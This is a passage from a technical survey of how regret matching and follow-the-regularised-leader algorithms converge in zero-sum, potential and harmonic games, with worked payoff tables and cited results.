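| **Row: first action** | $1/2 + \delta$ | $1/2$ |
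| **Row: second action** | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays its first action with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, which is almost 1, and Column plays its first action slightly less than half the time. Starting from uniform play, optimistic FTRL goes through three stages.

1. Column's second action earns more, so Column moves towards it. Row responds by moving towards the first action and soon passes the equilibrium probability.
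2. Column's first action is now better, but by at most $\delta$ per round. Column therefore needs on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to get back to its equilibrium strategy. Row's first action does better than the second throughout, and its accumulated lead grows to the order of $1/\delta$.
3. Column passes its equilibrium strategy, and Row's second action becomes the better one. Row still has to work off the accumulated lead, which takes on the order of $1/\delta$ more rounds. Row barely moves in that time, and Column drifts far past equilibrium.

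At the end of the third stage, the gap exceeds a constant that does not depend on $\delta$. Play then repeats the loop on a smaller scale and eventually converges. But $\delta$ can be as small as we like, so no convergence bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can hold. In a simulation with $\delta = 0.01$, optimistic multiplicative weights brought Row's probability of the first action within about $e^{-50}$ of 1, and Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision to compute it.

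Gradient descent-ascent avoids the delay because, once Row plays the first action with certainty, further good results for that action have no effect on later play. The proof covers the entropy, Euclidean and several other regularisers. Cai and colleagues conjecture that decreasing learning rates would not help, because they would slow the players further. They also see the result as consistent with RM's poor performance relative to RM+, since RM is a form of FTRL. However, the theorem does not cover RM.

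### Smoothing and restarts

One remedy is to smooth predictive RM+ by keeping its totals away from zero. Cai and colleagues showed in 2023 that the current strategies then converge to a single equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the profiles played so far has a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, but this bound does not cover the latest profile.

Restarting the algorithm turns this into a convergence rate for the current strategies. Cai and colleagues use the fact that in every zero-sum game, the gap is at least some constant $c > 0$ times the distance to the nearest equilibrium. A profile with a small enough gap is therefore at most half as far from equilibrium as the starting point, and such a profile appears within a fixed number of rounds. Small movement within a round indicates progress, so when the movement falls below a threshold, the algorithm keeps the current strategies, rescales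 the totals so that each player's sum to one, and halves the threshold, all without the user needing to know $c$.

With restarts, the gap stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor every round, which is called linear convergence. Each further decimal digit of accuracy then takes the same number of rounds, rather than ten or a hundred times as many as the last. The guaranteed factor can be very close to one, though. For the running game, $c = \sqrt{2}$, and the paper's best bound gives one more digit about every 1.3 million rounds.

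Like the other smoothed versions, the algorithm needs a step size suited to the size of the payoffs, so it is not scale-invariant.

### A penalty that moves with the players

Another remedy changes the game. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, showed that FTRL also cycles in sequential games with hidden information, then added a penalty to the payoffs to stop it. Each player pays for departing from a reference strategy $\mu_i$, and the opponent receives the payment, so the game remains zero-sum:

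$$\tilde{u}_i(x) = u_i(x) - \tau \sum_a x_i(a) \ln \frac{x_i(a)}{\mu_i(a)} + \tau \sum_b x_{-i}(b) \ln \frac{x_{-i}(b)}{\mu_{-i}(b)}.$$

The sums are relative entropies, which measure how far each strategy is from its reference. The quantity that plain FTRL conserves now decreases at a rate of at least $\tau$ times the relative entropy between the modified game's equilibrium and the current strategies. Play therefore spirals inward and converges to that equilibrium instead of cycling.

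It converges to the wrong point, however, because the penalty shifts the equilibrium. (With uniform reference strategies, the new equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium.) Perolat and colleagues correct this by repeatedly solving the modified game and using each solution as the next reference. In the running game with $\tau = 1$, the first few solutions are as follows.

| Step | Row's first action | Column's first action | Nash gap in the original game |
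|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The true equilibrium is 0.40 for both. At every step, the relative entropy between the true equilibrium and the solution falls by at least the relative entropy between the new solution and the old one. It can stop falling only when the solution equals its own reference. The penalty is then zero, so the solution is an equilibrium of the original game.

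This method suits neural networks because it needs no average, but the user has to choose $\tau$ and decide how long to run FTRL before moving the reference. A smaller $\tau$ shifts the equilibrium less but also weakens the pull that stops the cycling. Perolat and colleagues prove that the sequence of solutions reaches a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but they do not prove how fast.

### When the regret vector stops growing

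Increasing-regret predictive RM+ needs no restarts, penalty or step size. Zhang and colleagues proved that the extra-gradient version, which evaluates payoffs twice per round, produces at least one profile with a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ within $T$ rounds. In experiments, they saw the current strategies converge much faster, apparently at a linear rate, but could not explain why.

Li and Huang gave an explanation in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (September 2026). The length of each player's vector of totals acts as an inverse step size. It never shrinks, and it grows only through forecast errors. The squared errors have a finite sum, so the lengths approach finite limits and the effective step size settles at a positive value. For the running example game, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 1,280 on the sum of the two players' lengths.

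Once the lengths stop growing, the only states play can keep returning to are those that a round leaves unchanged, and those are exactly the equilibria. To show that play doesn't drift among equilibria in games that have many, Li and Huang adapt a proof by Nguyen and colleagues. They take any equilibrium and weight each player's totals by that player's equilibrium probabilities. The weighted sum never decreases and has an upper limit, so play cannot drift. The current strategies therefore converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite payoff table.

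The linear rate requires more. Suppose that the equilibrium is unique, and let $B$ be the payoff table restricted to the actions it uses, with the value of the game subtracted from every entry. Let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of $B$, the most by which $B$ can stretch a vector. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the limits of the sums of each player's totals, the limiting step size is $\eta_\infty = 1/\sqrt{c_1 c_2}$, and the condition is

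$$\eta_\infty\, \sigma < 1.$$

In the running game, the value is 1/5, so

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & -1.2 \\ -1.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $\sigma = 2.6$. The condition holds if $\sqrt{c_1 c_2}$ ends above 2.6.

Near the equilibrium, a small error rotates from round to round, as in matching pennies. Write $s$ for $\eta_\infty$ times one of the nonzero singular values of $B$. A plain step multiplies the matching component of the error by the complex number $1 \pm is$, whose size is $\sqrt{1 + s^2}$. This is always greater than one, so the error spirals outward. The extra-gradient step changes the factor to $1 - s^2 \pm is$, with size

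$$\sqrt{1 - s^2 + s^4},$$

which is less than one for $s$ between 0 and 1. The size is 0.995 at $s = 0.1$, reaches its minimum of 0.87 near $s = 0.71$, and returns to 1 at $s = 1$. The component that shrinks most slowly sets the overall rate. This rate depends on the game, so it does not contradict the lower bound for optimistic FTRL.

Li and Huang do not prove that every run satisfies the condition. They show that a limit with $\eta_\infty \sigma > 1$ repels almost all nearby play among the actions used in equilibrium. They expect the totals to keep growing and the step size to keep falling until the condition holds. However, in one family of symmetric games, a perfectly symmetric run can settle at a limit that violates the condition. When they slightly perturbed such runs, all 240 moved to a limit that satisfied it.

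They also ran the algorithm on 216 random games with 5, 20 or 50 actions per player, for at least 200,000 rounds each. They could determine the limit numerically in 184 games, and all 184 met the condition. The median of $\eta_\infty \sigma$ was 0.79, and the largest value was 0.9985. In the other 32 games, the gap reached exactly zero after finitely many rounds. Among the 155 games where they could fit a rate, the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000. The condition therefore seems easy to meet in practice, though some runs met it only narrowly.

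Assuming a unique equilibrium is a more serious restriction. Almost every table of random payoffs has a unique equilibrium, but a sequential game written as a table usually has many. Li and Huang tested two such games, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, whose table has 7,808 actions per player. Their formula still matched the measured rates to within half a percent. At those rates, each further digit of accuracy takes about 45 rounds in Kuhn poker and 220 in Goofspiel. These figures apply only near the equilibrium, and the theory does not predict how many rounds it takes to get there or the final length of the vectors, which determines the rate.

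### One payoff evaluation per round

In November 2026, Li and Huang extended the analysis to the version that uses the last round's payoffs as its forecast and so evaluates payoffs only once per round. The lengths again have finite limits, but the condition is stricter, since the product $\eta_\infty \sigma$ must be below $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with simultaneous updates and below 2/3 with alternating ones. The best possible factor per round improves from 0.87 to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.

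Li and Huang tested this version on 240 random games. Of these, 163 had a mixed equilibrium that passed their uniqueness test, and every run on those games ended below the threshold for its update order. Sixteen alternating runs settled between 0.58 and 2/3, where simultaneous play should be unstable. When Li and Huang restarted these runs from there, play moved away under simultaneous updates and converged under alternating ones. For small step sizes, alternation also doubles the speed of convergence.

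Optimistic gradient descent-ascent with a step size tuned by hand for each game still converged faster. Without any tuning, the self-adjusting algorithm reached a median of 72% of that rate, measured by the logarithm of the gap.

### The order of updates can decide whether play converges

Nguyen and colleagues proved that alternation can determine whether half-prediction RM+ converges. The table shows Row's payoffs in their example.

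| | Column: rock | Column: paper | Column: scissors | Column: fourth action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Row: paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| **Row: scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row: fourth action** | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The first three actions are rock, paper and scissors, and the fourth is worse than all of them, whatever the opponent does. In the unique equilibrium, both players use each of the first three actions a third of the time.

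In plain rock-paper-scissors, uniform starting strategies would already be an equilibrium, and the players would not change them. Here, the fourth action loses 4 against rock but only 3 against paper or scissors, so after one simultaneous round both players move to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and never use the fourth action again. The Nash gap at that point is 0.2. Since the game is symmetric and the players start with the same strategy, they use identical strategies in every later round. These strategies move away from the equilibrium, and the gap eventually stays above any number smaller than $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$.

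With alternating updates, the same algorithm converges to the equilibrium from the same start. Nguyen and colleagues prove that alternating half-prediction RM+ converges to a single equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, and that the best profile among the first $T$ has a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. They give no convergence rate for the latest profile.

Alternation alone is not enough, since alternating RM+ without prediction failed to converge in the three-action game. The amount of prediction also seems to matter. Nguyen and colleagues found games in which prediction multipliers of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1/3 left the current strategies oscillating with a large gap after a billion alternating rounds, while a multiplier of 1/2 reduced the gap to the limit of numerical precision. The version with full prediction converged in the three-action game, but nobody has proved that its current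 strategies always converge.

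## What do the algorithms find in games that are not zero-sum?

Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only that the joint record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Whether regret matching (RM) and follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) also reach a Nash equilibrium depends on the game and on the version of the algorithm.

### From low regret to a coarse correlated equilibrium

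Let $\mu$ be the joint distribution that results from picking one of the $T$ rounds of self-play at random and using that round's strategies. Player $i$'s expected payoff under $\mu$ is the average of $u_i(x^t)$ over the rounds. If player $i$ commits to an action $a'$ while the others follow $\mu$, the expected payoff is the average of $u_i(a', x_{-i}^t)$. The gain from committing is therefore

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(a', x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x^t)\right] \le \frac{R_i^T}{T}.$$

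No player can gain more than the largest average regret by switching to a fixed strategy, so $\mu$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to that error. The bound does not depend on the number of players, so RM needs no more rounds to guarantee a given error with seven players than with two.

The proof compares payoffs against strategies from the same round, so it requires simultaneous updates. In their 2025 paper on regret matching, Anagnostides and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result extends to alternating updates in general. For alternating RM+ in potential games, they prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$.

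A small game shows how much weaker this is than a Nash equilibrium. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | Column: first action | Column: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: first action** | 2 | 0 |
| **Row: second action** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both players play the first action in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. Each earns 3/2 on average. Always playing the first action would have earned 1, and always playing the second would have earned 1/2, so neither player has positive regret. But each player's average strategy is (1/2, 1/2). If both follow it independently, each earns 3/4 on average, and either could gain 1/4 by switching to the first action.

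RM would not produce this sequence, because from uniform play it moves both players to the first action in round two and keeps them there. The example shows only that a proof of convergence to Nash equilibrium has to use more than low regret.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the coarse correlated equilibria in which players randomise independently are exactly the Nash equilibria. If all the current strategies converge, $\mu$ approaches independent play of the limiting strategies. Low regret makes this limit a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the limiting strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A no-regret algorithm can therefore fail to approach a Nash equilibrium only if the current strategies do not converge, as in Shapley's game, a small general-sum game that researchers use as a benchmark.

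### Faster rates with optimism

Optimistic FTRL also approaches coarse correlated equilibria faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. The argument for zero-sum games does not apply here, because it relies on the sum of the regrets never being negative, which limits how much the players can change their strategies. In the alternating example above, both regrets are negative and fall by 1/2 per round, so they do not limit these changes.

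Syrgkanis and colleagues used a simpler argument in 2015. With learning rate $\eta$, each strategy moves by an amount of order $\eta$ per round. The forecasts are then wrong by an amount of order $\eta$, and the squared errors add up to order $\eta^2 T$. Each player's regret is therefore at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta} + \eta \cdot \eta^2 T.$$

Setting $\eta = T^{-1/4}$ makes both terms of order $T^{1/4}$, so the distance from coarse correlated equilibrium shrinks like $T^{-3/4}$. Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich proved in 2021 that optimistic multiplicative weights has regret of order $(\log T)^4$. Ashkan Soleymani, Georgios Piliouras and Gabriele Farina reduced this to order $\log T$ in 2025 with a variant that slows a player's learning when their regret becomes very negative. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error now shrinks like $1/T$, as it does for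 average strategies in zero-sum games.

### Why no such algorithm finds Nash equilibria efficiently in every game

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists follows a path that may be exponentially long. An efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give efficient algorithms for the whole class, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that the hardness extends to ε-Nash equilibria of two-player games when ε shrinks polynomially with the number of actions.

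Each round of RM or FTRL in a two-player game takes little computation. If either algorithm always reached an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of rounds polynomial in $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$, it would therefore be the efficient algorithm that nobody expects to find. The hardness result does not show which games take long or whether play eventually converges.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves a different kind of obstacle, without relying on any unproved assumption about computation. A rule is uncoupled if a player's behaviour does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. The result covers deterministic rules in continuous time that set each player's next movement from the current strategies. For every uncoupled rule of this kind, there are games with a unique Nash equilibrium that play fails to reach.

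RM and FTRL are uncoupled because each player's updates use only that player's own payoffs. The theorem applies most directly to multiplicative weights, a form of FTRL, in continuous time, where the current strategies determine how play changes. RM also depends on regret totals that cannot be recovered from the current strategy, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.

Randomness and memory can get around the result. Players who search at random until nobody wants to change can find an equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell found that in games with a pure equilibrium, remembering the last two rounds is enough, but remembering only the last one is not. These procedures are slow because they resemble exhaustive search. Hart and Yishay Mansour showed that in some games, every uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players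 to reach a Nash equilibrium, whereas regret-based rules reach approximate correlated equilibria in polynomially many rounds.

### Strict equilibria attract FTRL, mixed ones do not

In a strict equilibrium, each player plays a single action and would earn less by switching to any other. FTRL converges to such an equilibrium if it starts close enough to it. As long as the other players mostly play their equilibrium actions, the total payoff of player $i$'s equilibrium action grows by at least some fixed amount $c > 0$ more per round than that of any alternative.

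A bound from the 2026 paper on FTRL by Anagnostides and colleagues turns this lead into probabilities. If an action's total payoff is $\gamma$ behind the leader's, FTRL plays it with probability at most

$$\frac{\text{range of the regulariser}}{\eta\,\gamma}.$$

Once the leads are large enough, all players stay close to the equilibrium, which makes the leads grow further. Each other action's probability falls at least as fast as $1/t$, and exponentially fast under multiplicative weights.

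The players can converge to a poor equilibrium. In the game above, both choosing the second action is a strict equilibrium worth 1 to each player, half as much as both choosing the first. If both start with probability 0.7 on the second action, that action earns 0.7 and the first earns 0.6, so multiplicative weights takes them to the worse equilibrium. They reach the better one if they start with probability 0.6 on the second action.

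Emmanouil-Vasileios Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Lampros Flokas and colleagues proved in 2020 that strict equilibria are the only ones that are stable and attracting under continuous-time FTRL, meaning that play starting near the equilibrium stays near it and converges to it.

An equilibrium in which every player uses all their actions cannot attract FTRL, because it would have to shrink a whole region of starting points to a single point, and FTRL preserves volume. This property, which also produces cycling in zero-sum games, holds with any payoffs and any number of players because how fast a player's accumulated payoffs change depends only on what the others do. The argument does not rule out convergence to strict equilibria, because FTRL with an entropy regulariser reaches them only as the payoff differences grow without limit.

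### What happens to dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the opponents play. A coarse correlated equilibrium can put positive probability even on strictly dominated actions. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, gives an example in which Column always receives zero and Row's payoffs are as follows.

| | Column: a | Column: b |
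|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row: B** | 0 | 2 |
| **Row: C** | −1 | 1 |

C always earns Row 1 less than B. Yet the distribution that puts 1/2 on (A, a), 1/4 on (B, b) and 1/4 on (C, b) is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Row earns 5/4 under it, and would earn at most 1 by committing to a single action.

RM does better than this. Gibson proved that its current strategies stop using strictly dominated actions after finitely many rounds. In the example, C's total regret is always $T$ below B's, and B's total is at most $3\sqrt{3T}$ by RM's regret bound. C's total therefore stays negative after 27 rounds, and RM no longer plays C, provided that a player with no positive totals chooses among the highest ones. When all players use RM, the argument repeats, because removing the dominated actions may leave others dominated in the smaller game, and RM then drops those too.

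The theorem does not extend to RM+. Suppose Column plays a for a long time, so that Row settles on A with RM+ totals of (1, 0, 0). If Column then switches to b, the new regrets are (0, 2, 1), the totals become (1, 2, 1), and Row plays C with probability 1/4. Under RM, the total for C would still include the negative regret from the rounds when Column played a, which is an advantage here even though keeping old regrets slows RM down.

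No algorithm guarantees that a player's average strategy is undominated. Suppose Row can play A, B or C, and Column can play a or b. A earns Row 2 against a and −1 against b, B earns the reverse, and C always earns 1. If play alternates between (A, a) and (B, b), Row earns 2 every round and has no positive regret. But Row's average strategy mixes A and B equally and earns only 1/2 whatever Column plays, so C dominates it. Gibson therefore recommends using the current strategies in games with more than two players, which also saves the memory needed to store averages.

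He tested this in three-player Texas hold'em with counterfactual regret minimisation. The current strategies played as well as the averaged strategies his competition program used, and took a quarter of the time and half the memory to compute. That program had won the three-player events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It is unclear how much of this success comes from avoiding dominated actions, since nobody can identify many of them in a game of that size beyond obvious errors such as folding the best hand.

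Gibson also gives a guarantee for the average strategies in two-player games that are almost zero-sum. If the payoffs always add up to within $\delta$ of zero and each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the average strategies form a $2(\varepsilon + \delta)$-Nash equilibrium. The proof follows the zero-sum one, except that the payoffs cancel only to within $\delta$. For instance, if a poker house keeps at most 0.05 per hand, the average strategies approach a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. The result also covers poker strategies that developers made more aggressive by slightly altering the payoffs used to compute them. Some of these strategies beat top professionals.

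### How RM+ climbs in a potential game

In a potential game, a common function $\Phi$ tracks every player's gains. The action combination with the highest $\Phi$ is a pure Nash equilibrium, because any profitable deviation would raise $\Phi$ further. If players take turns and each update raises the mover's payoff, $\Phi$ keeps rising.

RM+ updates have this property. Suppose a player has totals $q$ and strategy $x$, faces payoffs $u$, and moves to totals $q'$ and strategy $x'$. Let $S'$ be the sum of the new totals. The new regrets $g$ are at a right angle to $q$, so

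$$\sum_a x'(a)\,u(a) - \sum_a x(a)\,u(a) = \frac{1}{S'}\sum_a q'(a)\,g(a) = \frac{1}{S'}\sum_a \left(q'(a) - q(a)\right) g(a).$$

No term in the last sum is negative. If an action did better than average, its total rises by $g(a)$, which contributes $g(a)^2$ to the sum. If it did worse, its total falls or stays at zero. The player's payoff therefore increases by at least $\delta^2 / S'$, where $\delta$ is the most the player could have gained by deviating.

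With payoffs of range 1, the totals after $t$ rounds add up to at most $m\sqrt{t}$. Anagnostides and colleagues consider a version in which players take turns and update only if they could gain more than ε. As long as at least one player can, $\Phi$ rises by at least $\varepsilon^2/(m\sqrt{t})$ in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds, that adds up to at least $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{T}/m$, which cannot exceed the range of $\Phi$. Alternating RM+ therefore reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium within

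$$1 + \frac{(m\,\Phi_{\text{range}})^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

rounds. Ordinary alternating RM+, in which everyone updates every round, also needs only order $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, but with a larger constant. Whether any form of regret matching in everyday use converges to Nash equilibria in potential games had been an open question for two decades.

For 21 actions and a potential of range 1, the formula gives 4.4 million rounds for ε = 0.1 and 44 billion for ε = 0.01. The guarantee is slow because large regret totals make each step small. If the totals stayed bounded, order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds would suffice, but nobody knows whether they do in potential games. Discounting keeps the totals bounded and so achieves this rate. If players multiply their totals by $1 - \gamma$ after every round, the bound on the number of rounds falls to $1 + m\,\Phi_{\text{range}}/(\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\gamma})$.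 With $\gamma = 0.01$, that is 2.1 million rounds for ε = 0.01.

When players update simultaneously, each responds to strategies that the others are about to abandon. In the shared-payoff game above, suppose Row starts with the first action and Column with the second.

| Round | Row's first action | Column's first action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
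| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At first the players swap actions and miss each other again. But each miss adds to their totals, which by round three are (2, 1) for both players, and they no longer switch entirely from one action to the other. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The squared length of a player's vector of totals grows every round by at least the square of what the player could have gained. Players who are far from equilibrium therefore soon have long vectors and take small steps, and once the steps are small enough, simultaneous updates also raise $\Phi$.

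If the totals start at zero, the proof guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium only after order $1/\varepsilon^8$ rounds. The bound improves to $1/\varepsilon^4$ if the totals start above a certain threshold, but the algorithm is then no longer scale-invariant. The bound also improves to $1/\varepsilon^4$ if the game is symmetric and all players start with the same strategy.

### Why RM can take exponentially long

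RM lacks the guaranteed improvement because it does not play the best action while that action's total regret is negative. Anagnostides and colleagues built a family of games in which these delays compound. In the smallest version that shows the pattern, both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **R2** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
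| **R3** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **R4** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The payoffs from 1 to 7 form a spiral. At (R1, C1), Row gains by moving to R4. Column then gains by moving to C4, Row by moving to R2, and so on. At each step, only one player can improve, and only by moving to the next payoff on the spiral. The players therefore cannot skip any payoff on the way to 7, the only pure equilibrium on the path.

Each player also has a fifth action, used only as the starting point, which has a payoff of 1/2 against the other player's first action and 0 otherwise. Running RM from these actions with simultaneous updates gives the following waiting times.

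| Common payoff | Rounds in which both players stay there |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 155 |
| 6 | 948 |

While the players earn 4, for example, Row's action R3 would earn nothing, so its total falls by 4 per round. Once Column moves to C2, R3 becomes the better action, but its total rises by only 1 per round. During each wait, the totals of later actions fall further, which makes the next wait longer. RM reaches the payoff of 7 for good in round 1,159. RM+, which starts the same way but never stores negative totals, does so in round 21.

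In a larger spiral with 11 actions per player, the last step provably takes RM at least 639 million rounds. In general, the number of rounds grows as $m^{\Omega(m)}$, meaning at least $m$ raised to some constant multiple of $m$. The bound holds for both simultaneous and alternating updates, and a modified construction extends it to uniform starting strategies.

RM still has low regret throughout. In these games, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to reach an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, but its current strategies take exponentially many rounds in $1/\varepsilon$ to form an ε-Nash equilibrium. These are worst-case games, and RM may be fast in others. Whether alternating RM always converges eventually in potential games is an open question.

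### Why FTRL gets stuck on old payoffs

FTRL also stores its whole history and falls into the same spiral. Suppose the players have spent 100 rounds at (R4, C1), and Column then switches to C4. Row now earns 3 with R4 and could earn 4 with R2. But against C1, R4 earned 2 per round and R2 earned nothing, so R2 is 200 behind in total payoff and catches up by only 1 per round.

With multiplicative weights and a learning rate of 0.1, Row at first plays R2 with probability about $e^{-20}$. After another 100 rounds, the probability is still about $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005. Row misses a gain of 1 per round for about 200 rounds because payoffs from a situation that no longer exists still affect its play.

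During the 300 rounds in which Row played R4, C4 would have earned Column 3 per round and C2 nothing, so C2 is 900 behind C4 when Row moves to R2. Column then takes about 900 rounds to switch to C2. The next two delays last about 4,400 and 26,500 rounds.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that FTRL can need $2^{\Omega(m \log m)}$ rounds in two-player potential games. The result holds for every regulariser that treats all actions alike, including the entropy and Euclidean ones, and for learning rates that fall like $1/t^\alpha$ with $0 \le \alpha < 1$. A falling rate makes players mix more, but the deficits of later actions grow in proportion to $t$, which outweighs this effect. The result covers multiplicative weights, so not all forms of mirror descent are fast in these games. However, projected gradient ascent reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

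These stalls are hard to detect from the strategies alone. With a small enough learning rate, FTRL never lowers the potential, even with simultaneous updates, and the sum of its squared movements stays bounded. The strategies therefore slow down and look as if they have converged. But a player may still be able to gain a lot by deviating, unlike in gradient ascent, where steps close to zero mean that the players are near equilibrium.

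Any no-regret algorithm reaches a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium within $\exp(O(1/\varepsilon^2))$ rounds if players take turns and move only when the proposed strategy improves their payoff by at least $\varepsilon$. Each move raises the potential by at least $\varepsilon$, which limits the number of moves. Between moves, the total elapsed time can grow by a factor of order $1/\varepsilon$, because new payoffs may have to outweigh those from all earlier rounds. The lower bound for FTRL also applies under this restriction, so exponential time is sometimes unavoidable.

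Fictitious play can be even slower with many players. In a potential game with $n$ players and two actions each, it can take $2^{\Omega(2^n)}$ rounds. Each combination of actions is a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, and the construction uses a long path along the edges that never comes next to an earlier part of itself. As in the spiral, play must follow the whole path.

### Does FTRL always get there eventually?

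An exponential lower bound still allows play to converge eventually. In October 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues showed in *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* that FTRL can also fail to converge at all. Their result is for continuous-time FTRL with the Euclidean regulariser, maximising a general smooth function on a bounded region rather than playing a finite potential game.

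Two variables of the counterexample trace an endless oscillation,

$$x_2 = \sin\left(\frac{\pi x_1}{1 - x_1}\right),$$

while $x_1$ creeps towards 1. The function is almost flat there, so the movement becomes ever slower. Another 1,024 variables start at zero and never move. At any late enough moment, increasing at least one of them would raise the function at a rate that stays above a fixed positive number. Over each full oscillation, however, every one of these variables faces more discouragement than encouragement. FTRL responds to the accumulated total, which stays negative, so it never acts on the improvement available at the moment. The function's value never falls, yet FTRL never approaches a point where no small change would help.

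The construction needs a function that is infinitely differentiable but not analytic, meaning that near at least one point, its Taylor series does not reproduce it. In a finite potential game, the potential is a polynomial in the players' probabilities, and polynomials are analytic. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the opposite result for every such game: continuous-time FTRL with the Euclidean regulariser converges to a single Nash equilibrium from any starting point.

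For finite games, the paper adds a guarantee of eventual convergence. It gives no rate, so the exponential delays remain possible, and it does not cover updates in discrete rounds. Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos had shown in 2009 that the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights converges from almost every starting point in congestion games, which are equivalent to potential games. For almost all choices of costs, it reaches a pure equilibrium. In discrete time with a large learning rate, play can become chaotic.

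### Harmonic games and optimistic FTRL

Harmonic games are in a sense the opposite of potential games. In a potential game, the players' incentives all point uphill on one function, whereas in a harmonic game they balance out. A game is harmonic if there are positive weights $\mu_i(b)$ for every player's actions such that, at every action combination $a$,

$$\sum_i \sum_b \mu_i(b) \left[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\right] = 0.$$

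The weighted gains and losses from all possible deviations by single players cancel.

The zero-sum running example is harmonic, with the equilibrium probabilities 2/5 and 3/5 as weights for both players. If both play the first action, Row would lose 3 by switching and Column would gain 3. Both changes have weight 3/5, so they cancel. If Row plays the first action and Column the second, Row would gain 2 with weight 3/5 and Column would lose 3 with weight 2/5, so the weighted changes cancel again. Every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions is harmonic. Harmonic games can have more than two players and payoffs whose sum varies, and their equilibria need not form a convex set. Every finite game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part, up to payoff differences that do not affect incentives.

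The balance condition extends to mixed strategies. If each player's weights are rescaled to add up to one, they form a strategy profile $w$, which is a Nash equilibrium. Let $m_i$ be the sum of player $i$'s weights before rescaling. For every profile $x$,

$$\sum_i m_i \left[u_i(w_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\right] = 0.$$

Under continuous-time FTRL, the left-hand side determines how fast the weighted Bregman divergence between $w$ and the current strategies changes. The divergence therefore stays constant, and the players circle the equilibrium as they do in matching pennies.

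In discrete rounds, the direction of the error in each step determines whether play moves away from the equilibrium or towards it. Plain FTRL uses the payoffs at the start of each step and drifts away. A step based on the payoffs at its end would land slightly closer to the equilibrium, but the player cannot know those payoffs in advance. Optimistic FTRL approximates this step by forecasting the payoffs, and extra-gradient FTRL does so by taking a trial step first.

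Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, turned this picture into a rate. Earlier work had shown only that the current strategies of both methods converge eventually. If $w_\infty$ is the equilibrium that the players approach and $D$ is the Bregman divergence, the October 2026 result is

$$D(w_\infty \,\|\, x^{t+1}) \le 2\kappa\, D(w_\infty \,\|\, x^0)\, e^{-\gamma \eta^2 t},$$

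where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest $m_i$ and $\gamma > 0$ depends on the game, the regulariser and the starting point. The Nash gap also shrinks by a constant factor per round. The equilibrium need not be unique, and among those that satisfy the balance condition, the players reach the one with the smallest weighted divergence from their starting point.

The theorem covers the entropy regulariser and others that keep every probability positive, but not the Euclidean one. It also needs a regularity condition, which rules out games where the players' incentives shrink too quickly near an equilibrium. This condition always holds in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. In polymatrix harmonic games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that plain FTRL moves away from equilibria that use all actions, and does so at a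 geometric rate while it is within a fixed distance of them.

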